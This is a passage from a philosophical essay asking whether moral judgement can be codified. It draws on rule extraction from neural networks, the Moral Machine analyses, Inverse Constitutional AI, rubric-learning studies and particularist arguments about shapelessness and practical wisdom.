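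*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures an explanation's accuracy by the strength of the guarantee and its simplicity by the efficiency of the proof. This makes understanding a matter of degree. A list of 10,000 rules might earn some credit if it made a network with a million possible cases quicker to check, even though nobody could take in the list.

Researchers cannot yet do this for networks that read ordinary prose. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to construct such proofs automatically with a tool that breaks a network's activity into features across many layers. On small language models that write children's stories, the method gave useful guarantees for single layers but not for a whole model, because the features interacted too much. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof-based methods still work only on small models.

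### Whom a very long rule would vindicate

Suppose every verdict on the 10,000-rule list is morally correct. The list would then refute the strongest opponents of codification. Thériault quotes one of them, the particularist Margaret Little, as doubting that any principles could codify morality, "even very complicated ones". Little could reply only by denying that the rules are principles, perhaps because they are too narrow to explain anything.

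Nobody could deduce what to do from the list, so it would not count against McDowell's claim that virtuous people do not deduce what to do from a universal principle. It would also disappoint defenders of codes who want one principle both to explain what is right and to guide action, an ambition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Kant. Many utilitarians would be less troubled, since they already separate the standard of what is right from the guide people use to decide, and some think the true principle implies that people should not use it as a guide.

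Guarini describes a hypothetical case between generalism and particularism. In it, mathematical analysis of a network shows that certain features tend strongly to count for or against acts, and that nobody could master the cases without such tendencies. But no list in ordinary language that is short enough to survey could state all the conditions on them. The need for general tendencies would favour generalism, and the impossibility of stating them usefully would favour particularism. Guarini does not claim that any of this is true of moral reasons, and he sees no reason to think it true of his own small network.

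So a very long rule would show that a finite moral code exists, but also that people can't reason from it. The second conclusion might not last, because a rule's length depends on the concepts available for stating it. The majority policy needs 167,960 if–then rules, but anyone who can count features can state it in one sentence. In a related example from Guarini, someone who condemns both rape and enslavement may suddenly see them as similar on learning the concept of autonomy. Opponents of codification who rely on a code's length would therefore have to argue that no concept people could learn would make it much shorter.

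## What do such curves show for moral judgements?

The most detailed curve for moral judgements comes from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a driverless car should spare. The curve measures how accurately rules predict people's decisions, not how closely they match a network's, but the researchers used a trained network to find out which rules were missing. Other researchers have extracted short lists of principles from people's choices between chatbot answers, though most of those choices are not moral judgements.

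### A scoring rule for 15 million decisions

Each Moral Machine dilemma involved up to 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a male doctor or a dog. Pedestrians could be crossing legally, illegally or without a signal. The experiment collected about 40 million decisions. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed the 15,226,477 of these in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

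Their models give each group a value:

v = Σ u<sub>i</sub>l<sub>i</sub> + Σ λ<sub>m</sub>f<sub>m</sub>

In the first sum, l<sub>i</sub> is the number of characters of type i in the group and u<sub>i</sub> is the weight of each one. In the second, f<sub>m</sub> is 1 if principle m applies to the group and 0 if not, and λ<sub>m</sub> is the strength of that principle. The probability that a person saves the group on the left is

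e<sup>v(left)</sup> ÷ (e<sup>v(left)</sup> + e<sup>v(right)</sup>).

The probability is 50 percent if the two values are equal and 73 percent if the left group's value is higher by 1.

The "Utilitarian" model uses only the first sum and has 20 weights. The "Deontological" model uses only the second sum, which covers two principles. One penalises a group if saving it requires the car to swerve, and the other penalises a group that is crossing illegally. The "Hybrid" model uses both sums and has 22 weights. Agrawal and colleagues fitted each model to about 80 percent of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest.

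They also trained a neural network with over 3,000 weights on the same information. The network was less accurate than the Hybrid model when data were scarce, but with enough data it was more accurate, at 76.8 percent against 75.6. People's decisions therefore had some pattern that the Hybrid model's 22 weights missed.

### Finding the missing principles

The dilemmas where the Hybrid model's predictions differ most from people's answers are an unreliable place to look for that pattern. Each difference is partly the model's error and partly noise, and among so many dilemmas the largest differences are often noise. In the most extreme case, 99.4 percent of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 percent chose to kill the humans.

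Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the Hybrid model with the network. The two gave similar predictions for the odd dilemma (12 and 17 percent), so it no longer stood out. The largest remaining differences were in dilemmas where the car was heading for a human who was crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal that was crossing legally. The Hybrid model predicted that 64 to 75 percent of people would let the car hit the human, but only 20 to 37 percent did. In the model, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal.

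This suggested a new principle of saving the humans whenever one group is human and the other is animal. The next set of differences suggested a preference for the young over the old. Agrawal and colleagues recognised these as two of the six contrasts the Moral Machine's designers had built into its dilemmas, so they added the other four: fit and fat, more and fewer, female and male, and high and low status. In later rounds they added contrasts involving pregnant women, doctors and criminals, and then let each contrast depend on the crossing signal and on which group the car was facing.

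| Model | Weights | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 2 | 0.630 | 0.631 |
| Utilitarian | 20 | 0.719 | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 22 | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| Hybrid with six contrasts | 28 | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| More contrasts | about 43 | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| Two-way combinations | about 127 | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| Three-way combinations | 211 | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 0.768 | 0.833 |
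| Estimated upper bound | – | 0.804 | 0.890 |

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen decision to save the left group higher than a randomly chosen decision to save the right one. The counts of 43 and 127 are based on the assumption that all the final contrasts were in place by the second round.

The published list for the final model has 211 weights: the original 22, plus nine for each of 21 contrasts. This count is ambiguous, because the same model needs at most 148. A contrast can occur in only six situations, since the car faces one of two groups and there are three possible signals, so six weights per contrast are enough. In the published list, three of the nine weights for each contrast can be calculated from the other six.

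Interpreting any of these weights on its own is also risky. In the final model, people's strong preference for humans appears in the contrast between humans and animals, which has a weight of 1.034. The individual weights for a man (0.339) and a dog (0.333) are almost equal.

### Are the later rules real?

From the Hybrid model onwards, the curve has a long tail. Going from 22 weights to 211 raises accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. The later weights could still capture real distinctions between cases, and there are two reasons to think they do.

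First, the extra weights shorten the total description. Agrawal and colleagues report the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that they appear to have divided by the number of decisions. With so many decisions, it converts almost directly into bits. Encoding each decision takes about 0.759 bits with the Hybrid model and 0.721 with the final one, so the final model saves about 580,000 bits over 15.2 million decisions. Its 189 extra weights would take about 6,000 bits at 32 bits each, and the saving is nearly 100 times that. With only 100,000 decisions, however, the weights would save about 3,800 bits, which is less than they take to encode. The best length for a code therefore depends partly on how many judgements there are to describe.

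The second reason is that new experiments confirmed most of what the later rounds suggested. The model had needed a separate contrast between criminals and animals because people did not extend their usual preference for humans to criminals. In a preregistered experiment, participants choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 percent less often than other humans, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

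Another finding concerned children who cross illegally. In the Moral Machine data, when the car was heading for a girl crossing illegally and the alternative was an old woman, 66 percent of people saved the girl. When each side also had an adult woman, only 53 percent saved the girl's side. People seem to have excused the child but not the adult with her. Agrawal and colleagues had predicted a difference in four comparisons, and the experiment found a significant difference in three of them. For a third finding, about how people treat pedestrians when there is no signal, the results matched all eight predictions.

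### The false plateau

For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues tried a standard automatic method. They gave a program the Hybrid model's features along with products of two or three of them, such as man × girl × female athlete. The program fitted a weight to each feature, discarded every feature whose weight could plausibly be zero, and repeated this until none could be discarded.

| Features kept | Accuracy | AUC |
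|---|---|---|
| 1,562 | 0.757 | 0.816 |
| 678 | 0.758 | 0.818 |
| 289 | 0.759 | 0.819 |
| 181 | 0.758 | 0.819 |

Together with the Hybrid model's 0.756 at 22 features, these figures form an almost flat curve. But the model with six contrasts and only 28 weights did slightly better than any of these models, and refining the contrasts brought accuracy up to the network's level. An investigator who had only the flat curve might wrongly conclude that 22 weights captured nearly all the pattern in people's decisions and that the rest was noise or unrelated exceptions.

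The advantage is clearer in the AUC than in the tiny difference between 0.759 and 0.760. The automatic method closed about a quarter of the gap between the Hybrid model and the network, the six contrasts almost half, and the final model more than four-fifths.

The automatic method failed because its rule language could not express the contrasts concisely, though each takes only a few words in ordinary language. "Humans against animals" applies only when every character on one side is human and every character on the other is an animal, so it depends on all 20 kinds of character. Agrawal and colleagues describe the six contrasts as at least as complex as twenty-way interactions, which are far more complex than products of three features.

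When Agrawal and colleagues gave the network the six contrasts as extra inputs, it performed better with small amounts of data but no better with large amounts. This suggests that the original network had learned on its own to construct the contrasts from the individual characters. If so, it contained principles that nobody had written into it but that the researchers could state in plain words once they knew where to look.

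However, the researchers knew how the Moral Machine's designers had constructed the dilemmas, and they drew four of the six contrasts from that knowledge, not from the network. The later contrasts are better evidence that the method can find unknown principles, since the designers had not deliberately varied whether someone was pregnant or a doctor.

Matching the network's accuracy also does not show that the final model copies the network. Agrawal and colleagues do not report fidelity, meaning how often the two agree, and at this accuracy they could disagree on up to 46 percent of decisions. In the fourth round, the choice model still predicted for some dilemmas that about 56 percent of people would kill the group on the left, while the network predicted about 30 percent.

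### How much was there to predict?

No rule could have reached 100 percent accuracy, because people disagreed about the same dilemmas. If 80 percent of people would swerve in a given dilemma, the best possible rule predicts "swerve" every time and is right 80 percent of the time. The noise ceiling is the average of these best possible scores over all the dilemmas, and it is a fairer comparison for the 76.8 percent accuracy than 100 percent is.

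Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this idea to measure how much of the predictable variation a theory captures:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) ÷ (error of a naive rule − lowest possible error).

The naive rule might be a random guess. A lookup table that stores the best single prediction for each distinct case provides an estimate of the lowest possible error when tested on answers not used to build it.

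One of their examples concerns how people value lotteries. The naive rule had an average squared error of 103.81, and expected utility theory reduced this to 99.67. Cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to overweight or underweight probabilities, had an error of 67.38. That left little room for improvement, because even the lookup table had an error of 65.58. Expected utility theory was therefore 11 percent complete and prospect theory 95 percent.

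Completeness can also correct a misleading comparison of error rates. A theory of how people play unfamiliar games was wrong about 49 percent of choices in one set of games and 44 percent in another, but people's choices in the second set were also more predictable. The theory was 68 percent complete for the first set and 67 percent for the second.

For the Moral Machine, a coin toss would be right half the time, and the estimated ceiling on accuracy is 80.4 percent. The completeness of the final model is therefore (0.768 − 0.5) ÷ (0.804 − 0.5), or 88 percent. By the same calculation, the network is also 88 percent complete, the model with six contrasts 86 percent, the Hybrid model 84 percent, the Utilitarian model 72 percent, and the Deontological model 43 percent.

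These figures are probably too low, because the ceiling is too high. Agrawal and colleagues point out that they tested their lookup table on the same answers they had used to build it. Suppose people are evenly split on a dilemma, so that no rule can be right more than half the time, but only three people answered it. At least two must agree, so a table that stores the majority answer will be right about at least two of the three, and will score 75 percent on average. The table also reproduces corrupted data perfectly, such as the 99.4 percent who apparently chose to save the animals.

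Testing the table on new answers would remove this bias. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) does this for economic experiments, and notes that the table's error comes close to the best achievable when each question has many answers. But with only a few answers per dilemma, the table would often store the wrong majority, and the estimated ceiling would be too low.

We can still put limits on the true ceiling, which should be between the 76.8 percent that the network reached on new dilemmas and 80.4 percent. The Hybrid model is therefore between 84 and 96 percent complete, and the final model between 88 and 100 percent. We do not know whether the final model has captured everything there was to predict or misses a pattern that the network also missed.

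A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit anything. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a second measure, restrictiveness, which is how badly a model fits artificial data. Nobody has reported the restrictiveness of the final Moral Machine model, but its 211 weights could not reproduce arbitrary verdicts on a very large number of dilemmas.

### What the Moral Machine leaves out

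A completeness figure applies only to the features and cases it was measured on. Fudenberg and colleagues stress this about prospect theory, because every lottery in their data had only two possible outcomes. The Moral Machine is at least as restricted. Each dilemma can be written as 42 numbers, and nobody in it has made a promise, told a lie or had any relationship with the person deciding. A code that captures almost everything predictable in these dilemmas may therefore still leave out most of morality.

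The models also pool everyone's answers. Suppose half the participants always save the younger group and the other half always save the larger one. Each person follows a one-rule code, but whenever the two codes conflict, the pooled answers split evenly and the disagreement counts as noise. A model that also took the participant's identity as an input could have a higher accuracy ceiling.

Studies of individuals give some idea of how much pooling can hide. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted a separate decision tree to each of a group of court judges, using a solver that finds the best small tree. Three of the trees were 92.5, 91.8 and 84.4 percent accurate. Several judges were harder to describe. One judge's tree was only 77.5 percent accurate, even though some of its leaves covered fewer than 20 cases, a sign that it had begun to memorise them. Because the solver finds optimal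 trees, a careless search is unlikely to explain the low accuracy. That judge may have been inconsistent or relied on facts that the data did not record.

### Extracting principles in plain English

Inverse Constitutional AI avoids fixing the vocabulary in advance by letting a language model write the rules. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, named it after constitutional AI, in which developers give a model a written list of principles, or constitution, to follow. The inverse method starts with people's choices between pairs of texts and looks for the list of at most n principles that best reproduces them. It has five steps:

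1. A language model looks at each pair and the person's choice, and suggests principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and the program counts how often the principle gives the right answer, gives the wrong one or does not apply.
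5. The program discards principles that do not help or that apply to less than 10 percent of pairs, and keeps the n with the most right answers minus wrong ones.

To test the result, a language model reads the finished list and tries to reproduce the original choices.

Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on choices they had made up from three known principles, with ten pairs for each. One set concerned cats and dogs, the colours green and blue, and flavours of ice cream. On average, a list of one principle reproduced 52 percent of the choices, three principles 75 percent, five 87 percent and ten 90 percent.

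The curve flattens after five principles, although only three rules generated the data, because the method produced lists that repeated some rules. The best list of five had one principle about cats, two about ice cream and two about colour, so a list of three could easily have missed a rule because another appeared twice. A curve can therefore level off at more principles than there are rules behind the data. Findeis and colleagues also tested these lists on the same 30 pairs they had used to build them, so the measured accuracy may be too high.

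The results were weaker for real preferences. Findeis and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by four people. They built lists of five principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the majority choice 68.5 percent of the time with such a list and 72.6 percent of the time without any principles. The model had already learned what people tend to prefer, so a curve for these data would start near its highest point and then fall.

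This makes it hard to tell how much the principles contribute. Like a moral rule that uses the word "cruel", the principle "select the more helpful answer" leaves much of the judgement to whoever applies it, in this case the language model. Findeis and colleagues addressed this by reversing all the choices, so that the model's own preferences would tend to give wrong answers. GPT-4o then scored 26.9 percent without principles and 66.4 percent with them, so the lists did add information. When the researchers repeated this with the full collection, the score with principles was 61.5 percent.

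Even here, a shorter code would have done better. Reversing GPT-4o's own choices scored 72.3 percent, so the single rule "choose the answer you like less" beats the five extracted principles. The rule is this short only because the language model already contains the rest of what is needed to apply it.

Findeis and colleagues also warn that very different lists can reproduce the same choices equally well, so a successful list need not state the principles that people used. Some lists for AlpacaEval included a preference for redundant information, which probably nobody consciously held. Lists also transferred poorly between groups. A list tailored to one group chosen for its unusual preferences matched 77 percent of that group's choices, but only 38 percent of the choices of a second such group, which is worse than chance.

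### Longer lists of criteria

More recent studies call their principles rubrics, and several report that short lists work very well. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) extracted about 60 criteria from 70 pairs of answers and grouped them under five headings. With these criteria, a small language model scored 80.9 percent on a standard test of preferences, while a similar model trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2 percent. Xie and colleagues conclude that the information in people's preferences is "highly compressible".

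Their own results suggest a more cautious conclusion, that the 60 criteria describe only a correction to the small model's judgements. The criteria improved its score by 6.5 percentage points, so it had scored about 74.4 percent without them. Most of the information it needed about people's preferences was already in its weights.

Two studies measured accuracy at several list lengths. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) used preferences involving images as well as text, and *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) used a test called RubricBench. The table compares them with the planted preferences.

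| Source | Accuracy by number of principles |
|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues, planted preferences | 1: 52%; 3: 75%; 5: 87%; 10: 90% |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | 1: 69.8%; 5: 70.2%; 10: 72.1%; 20: 74.4% |
| *Support Vector Rubrics* | 1: 81.5%; 6: 82.8%; 8: 81.2%; 12: 82.6% |

The second curve is almost flat up to five criteria and then rises faster. An investigator who stopped at five would have mistaken the flat stretch for a plateau. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* suggests that one good criterion is enough to decide the easy comparisons, while the harder ones depend on finer distinctions that only a longer list includes.

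The third curve is flat throughout, but its horizontal axis differs from the others in counting the criteria that a program selects from a larger bank to reach a verdict. The curve therefore does not show that a single criterion would be enough for all cases. Some of the errors also seem impossible to fix with any list of criteria. Of 42 pairs that two competing systems both got wrong, 18 were matters of taste.

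Counting criteria can mislead in other ways. *PReMISE* (2026) points out that a list of 20 criteria might apply to only 3 percent of questions, or express a single preference in 20 ways. It therefore also measures how often the criteria apply and how many independent dimensions they cover.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* instead uses a program to find the features that distinguish the answers in each pair, then tests which of those features people prefer. Across seven collections of preferences, a few readable features accounted for most of the predictive success of models that nobody can read. The rest may include patterns that these features cannot express, like the gap between the Hybrid model and the network.

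### Open-ended moral judgement

We should expect more exceptions when people can describe any situation they like. Delphi, a language model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was an early attempt to judge such descriptions. They trained it on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. For example, it judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save your child is okay, and that exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child is wrong.

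In 2023, Kavel Rao and colleagues collected exceptions like these on a large scale. They used language models to generate about 1.2 million combinations of contexts and explanations for 115,000 actions, with each context making an action more or less acceptable. That is about ten per action, but we can't infer from this how many rules a code would need, because a code has to state an exception such as "unless it is necessary to save a life" only once, even though it applies to thousands of different prohibitions.

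*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) interviewed people about how they would decide which patient should receive a kidney. Many justified their decisions with explicit rules, but the study suggests that covering every moral situation might take "an infeasibly large number of rules". This is a reasonable expectation, but the study did not measure how accuracy changes as rules are added.

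*Morality is Contextual* (2025) comes closer to a measurement. It groups situations into moral contexts according to how people judge them, and reports the number of contexts and how well the results match human judgements at different settings. Plotting that match against the number of contexts would give a kind of accuracy curve. A readable model that gives each feature a weight also predicted a situation's context with 82 percent accuracy, compared with 54 percent for the best standard method.

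No one appears to have published a curve of fidelity against rule count for Delphi or any other network that judges free-form moral descriptions. If a language model applied the rules, it might agree with Delphi on most cases even without any rules, because both had learned from similar text. The curve would therefore have to start at zero rules to show how much agreement the rules added.

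## Does a result about the network tell us anything about morality?

A fidelity–complexity curve describes a network's verdicts, but particularists and generalists disagree about right and wrong. An argument from one to the other needs premises that no curve can supply:

1. Rules of a certain length reproduce the network's verdicts, or no rules of that length do.
2. The network's verdicts match those of competent judges.
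3. The test cases are representative of the domain.
4. The people who labelled the cases used their own judgement and did not apply a rule book.
5. So competent judgement in that domain can, or cannot, be codified at that length.

Going from competent judgement to moral truth is a further step, since even the best judges could share a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that particularists and generalists typically agree that people have moral knowledge, so neither side is likely to reject this step outright. The second, third and fourth premises are more doubtful, and if any of them is false, morality can look more or less codified than it is.

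### Judges, cases and rule books

Furlan recounts four conditions that the bioethicist Tom Beauchamp sets for a considered judgement. It must be a moral judgement, be impartial, be made by someone competent to make it, and apply to all relevantly similar cases. Labels collected from strangers online come with little evidence that the people who gave them were impartial or competent.

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons imagine an adolescent who bangs the table and insists that a promise is a promise. A network trained on such a person's verdicts would yield a short rule about promises, even if mature adults recognised endless exceptions. A network trained on careless judges' verdicts would yield a longer set of rules, because the judges' inconsistencies would look like exceptions.

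People also disagree about who the competent judges are. Seo and Thorson argue in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* that whether someone is following a rule properly depends on a community that uses the rule. There may be no widely agreed community to consult about ethical rules, as disputes over abortion and capital punishment show. An investigator who chooses the judges may therefore have already taken a side on some of the cases.

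Seo and Thorson also retell a story that illustrates the problem of representative cases. Before a dinner party, the playwright Jean Kerr told her three young sons not to go into the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. They ate the daisies on the dining table. Her three rules would have scored 100 percent on test cases about living rooms, towels and bicycles, because a test contains only the kinds of case that someone thought to include.

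A collection of cases can also make morality look less orderly than it is. Suppose five rules give the right verdict in 99 percent of everyday situations, and an investigator tests them on a collection in which half the cases are counterexamples from philosophy journals. If the rules fail on all the counterexamples, they will score only 49.5 percent.

Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022, is the clearest example of the danger of a rule book. Groff and Symons explain that its developers trained it to follow 19 written rules, such as not lying and not pretending to have a body. An investigator who extracted about 19 principles from Sparrow would have recovered its developers' instructions and learned nothing about whether morality has a code. Labels based on a company policy with hundreds of clauses, many written for legal reasons, could produce a long tail even where morality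 is simple.

Even Sparrow might take many rules to describe accurately in some rule languages. One of its rules forbids conspiracy theories, but the developers gave it examples of what people usually regard as conspiracy theories instead of defining the term. If the extracted rules could not use the term "conspiracy theory", they might need a long list of clauses to replace it.

The fourth premise excludes only labels from people who were applying a list of rules someone else had given them. It should not exclude everyone who thinks in rules, because generalists believe that competent people often do, and excluding those people would assume that generalists are wrong.

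### Smoothed exceptions and memorised mistakes

A network trained on correct labels can also follow a simple code when morality does not. Suppose five rules give the right verdict in 98 percent of the 1,048,576 cases in our running example, and the other 2 percent are exceptions with no pattern. A network trained in a way that discourages memorisation might ignore the few exceptions in its training data, as if they were labelling errors, and follow the five rules everywhere. The rules would then have a fidelity of 100 percent and take 200 bits to write down, but describing the correct verdicts in full would take about 148,000 more bits to identify the roughly 21,000 exceptions.

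Suppose a single rule gives the right verdict in every case, but people randomly mislabel 5 percent of the 20,000 training cases. The network memorises all 1,000 mistakes and repeats each one in the cases most similar to it. The correct rule has a fidelity of about 95 percent, and each further clause reproduces the effects of one mistake. The curve therefore has a long tail of about 1,000 clauses, even though morality has only one rule.

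An investigator can detect both problems by having competent judges carefully label new cases and plotting the rules' accuracy on those cases beside their fidelity to the network. In the first example, fidelity reaches 100 percent while accuracy stays at 98. In the second, accuracy starts at 100 percent with one rule and falls to about 95 as added rules copy the network more closely. Falling accuracy suggests that the later rules describe the network's mistakes.

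The fresh labels may contain mistakes too, so a second judge should review every case where the rules and the label disagree. If each judge independently mislabels 2 percent of cases, the second judge will confirm 98 percent of the correctly labelled exceptions but only 2 percent of the mistaken labels. This check cannot expose a prejudice that both judges share.

### Frequency and stakes

Ordinary fidelity gives every case the same weight, so common kinds of case dominate it. A famous exception to the rule that lying is wrong is a lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. If one lie in 100,000 were of this kind, a rule without this exception would still match 99.999 percent of the correct verdicts about lies.

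The uncodifiability thesis is about exceptionless principles, and one genuine exception defeats such a principle, however rarely it occurs. Particularists build their case on such exceptions, so a code with 99 percent fidelity may leave out everything they and their opponents disagree about. The missing 1 percent could also be trivial questions of etiquette, and the percentage alone does not show which it is.

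A curve weighted by stakes would show how much of what matters a code gets right. Each case receives a weight according to how bad a wrong verdict would be, and the vertical axis shows

weighted fidelity = total weight of the cases where rules and network agree ÷ total weight of all cases.

Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 cases are everyday matters with a weight of 1, and 100 are matters of life and death. Five rules match the network on all the everyday cases and none of the life-and-death cases. Adding a sixth rule would make them match the network on half of the life-and-death cases.

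| Weight of each grave case | Weighted fidelity of five rules | Weighted fidelity of six rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| 100 | 49.7% | 74.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.0% | 54.5% |

The sixth rule would hardly be visible on an ordinary curve, and an investigator might see a plateau at five rules. With a weight of 1,000, the same rule raises fidelity by more than 45 percentage points.

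The search for rules must use the weights as well, or its first rules will cover common cases. TREPAN, for example, could rank its branches partly by their share of the total weight instead of their share of the cases. Grave cases also need their own sample, because a random sample of 10,000 cases would contain about 100 grave ones, and fidelity on those could be measured only to within about 10 percentage points.

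Setting the weights requires moral judgement, such as deciding how much worse a wrongful death is than a broken promise. A formula that assigned 10 to every injury and 1,000 to every death would already be a small moral code. McDowell argues that if morality is uncodifiable, nobody can rank concerns in advance for every situation. A particularist would therefore want judges to weigh each case separately.

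Those judges could be the people who labelled the cases, the people wrong verdicts would harm, or, for a network in public use, a legislature. None of these groups is neutral, but investigators can at least ask them to set the weights before anyone knows where the rules fail. They can then draw a separate curve with each group's weights. If the curves have similar shapes, the disagreement about weights makes little difference to the result.

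### The shapelessness claim

Some philosophers doubt that any rule in non-moral terms could capture moral concepts, however good the network and the test cases. Their examples often involve thick concepts such as "kind", "tactful" and "cruel", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts with thin ones such as "right" and "bad". Thick concepts are more specific, and they seem to describe an act as well as evaluate it.

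Margaret Little, whom Väyrynen quotes, uses the example of cruelty. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel. Little thinks we can't say what these acts have in common, or why the pain of a spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin gives a similar example about kindness. Refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it might be cruel, but it can be kind if her teeth are at risk. Sharing may be kinder after all if someone has just hurt her feelings.

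The acts that fall under a moral concept have a "shape" if some real similarity unites them. The shapelessness claim is that no similarity we could describe in non-moral terms does so. McDowell raised this possibility for all evaluative concepts, thin as well as thick, in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). On his view, someone who does not share the concern behind a concept may be unable to see why its instances belong together.

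Tsu explains that if all right acts, and only right acts, shared some non-moral feature, a principle could link that feature to rightness. Anyone who accepts the uncodifiability thesis denies that there are such principles, and so must also deny that right acts share such a feature, or "non-moral shape". Evidence of such a shape would count against the thesis.

Roberts (2011) says in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that if cruel acts had a non-moral shape, an outsider could learn to apply the word "cruel" as insiders do without engaging with their evaluations. A network could help to test whether this is possible. Roberts finds it implausible, and suggests that outsiders would fail because there is no non-moral feature for them to detect, but acknowledges that nobody has a decisive argument for or against shapelessness.

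A network given only non-moral descriptions of acts and insiders' verdicts on them is in much the same position as the outsider. If its verdicts about which new kinds of act are "cruel" matched insiders' verdicts as reliably as insiders' verdicts match one another, that would count against Roberts's prediction. A short rule extracted from the network in non-moral terms would be stronger evidence, because it would describe the shape. A language model would be a poor test, because its training text is full of insiders' evaluations.

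Defenders of shapelessness could reply that the rule will fail in cases nobody has tried. Väyrynen takes shapelessness to be a claim about all possible instances of a concept, and no test can include them all. But this reply becomes less convincing each time the rule succeeds on a new kind of case.

A long tail would be much weaker evidence for shapelessness than a short rule would be against it. As Väyrynen points out, shapelessness does not follow if the non-moral pattern is merely too complex for language or thought. Over any range an investigator can measure, a rule with 10,000 clauses could produce the same curve as the absence of any unifying similarity.

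Väyrynen uses examples from other fields to support the argument that shapelessness is not peculiar to morality. We may be unable to say what all painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain, yet "painful" is not an evaluative term. Similarly, a description of genes may not pick out the bodily structures that biologists study, because a structure may develop unchanged after a gene is removed if other genes do the same job. An investigator could follow up this argument by drawing curves for "cruel" and "painful". If both had long tails, the tail for "cruel" would be weak evidence of anything peculiar to ethics.

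Roberts thinks the claim commits its defenders to particularism. Väyrynen replies that a shapeless concept could still appear in many separate principles of the form "acts with non-moral feature F are cruel, other things being equal", even if the features have nothing in common. In rule extraction, such principles would look like a list of unrelated rules with exceptions.

### The appeal to supervenience

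Jackson, Pettit and Smith use supervenience, the principle that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other way, to argue against shapelessness. They start from what they regard as a platitude, that words apply to things because of how things are. This is why critics ask defenders of abortion why they oppose infanticide, and ask people who reject contraception as unnatural why they accept spectacles. If wrong acts had no non-moral similarity, the three argue, our use of "wrong" would not respond to any pattern in how things are.

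McDowell argued that the supervenience of moral verdicts on non-moral facts does not guarantee that cases with the same verdict form a group anyone could recognise in non-moral terms.

Policy C, the table of coin tosses, shows that McDowell is right about this. Each combination of features has exactly one verdict, so two cases with different verdicts always differ in at least one feature. The policy therefore satisfies supervenience, yet no rule describes it in noticeably fewer bits than the full table. Any network that always gives the same output for the same input also satisfies supervenience, so we can't use supervenience to predict whether a curve will have a plateau, a long tail or the straight line of a random table.

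The platitude requires more than this, and Tsu divides it into two requirements. Unless there is a good reason otherwise, similar things should get the same word, and dissimilar things should get different words. Policy C fails the first requirement because changing a single feature reverses the verdict about half the time, without explanation. Under the majority policy, which counts features, only 18 percent of single-feature changes reverse the verdict, and each reversal has an explanation.

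Tsu argues that shapelessness would conflict only with the second demand, and perhaps not even with that, because a shared way of life may be a good reason to apply one word to dissimilar acts. Both demands depend on a measure of similarity. A rule language can supply one if we count cases as more similar when a shorter rule picks them out. Investigators would then have to defend their choice of rule language, but they could test whether moral verdicts group similar cases together.

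### Practical wisdom as a power

Groff and Symons object to trying to capture wise judgement in rules at all. They draw on Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which is the ability to recognise the right thing to do in a particular situation. Aristotle distinguished people with good habits from people who are also wise. Because habits are regular, Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that a machine could acquire them, and could even meet our expectations in new situations. They compare such a machine to a nice teenager. They think it would still be unable to tell when to break a rule and what to do instead.

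Groff and Symons say the missing rule is "do what the phronimos would do", where the *phronimos* is the person with practical wisdom. The rule is neither long nor complex, but it is useless to anyone who is not already wise. They conclude that wisdom is a power, a capacity whose exercise we cannot describe as a regular sequence of situations and responses, and if they are right, no program has wisdom.

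Groff and Symons give examples of conflicts between different kinds of value. Someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, but keeping the promise would mean missing the only chance to see a favourite band, and some people would forgive them for going. In medicine, respect for one patient may conflict with fairness to many. Developers could train a machine on examples of both, but Groff and Symons ask how it would decide which should prevail. A third set of examples might teach it to rank the two, but it might then need a fourth to decide when that ranking applied.

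This regress does not arise if the training labels are verdicts on whole cases, because the network can then learn how to weigh the values. Guarini's small network, for example, learned that killing outweighs escaping a burden. Groff and Symons could answer that the weighting it learned only reflects what its labellers usually thought, and that a wise person might see a reason to weigh the values differently in the next case.

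No curve could refute the part of Groff and Symons's position that concerns what wisdom is. Even if a short code matched a wise person's verdict in every case anyone had tried, they could still say that the person exercised a power and the code only described the results. They define *phronesis* as something no program can capture, so the definition cannot show that anybody has it.

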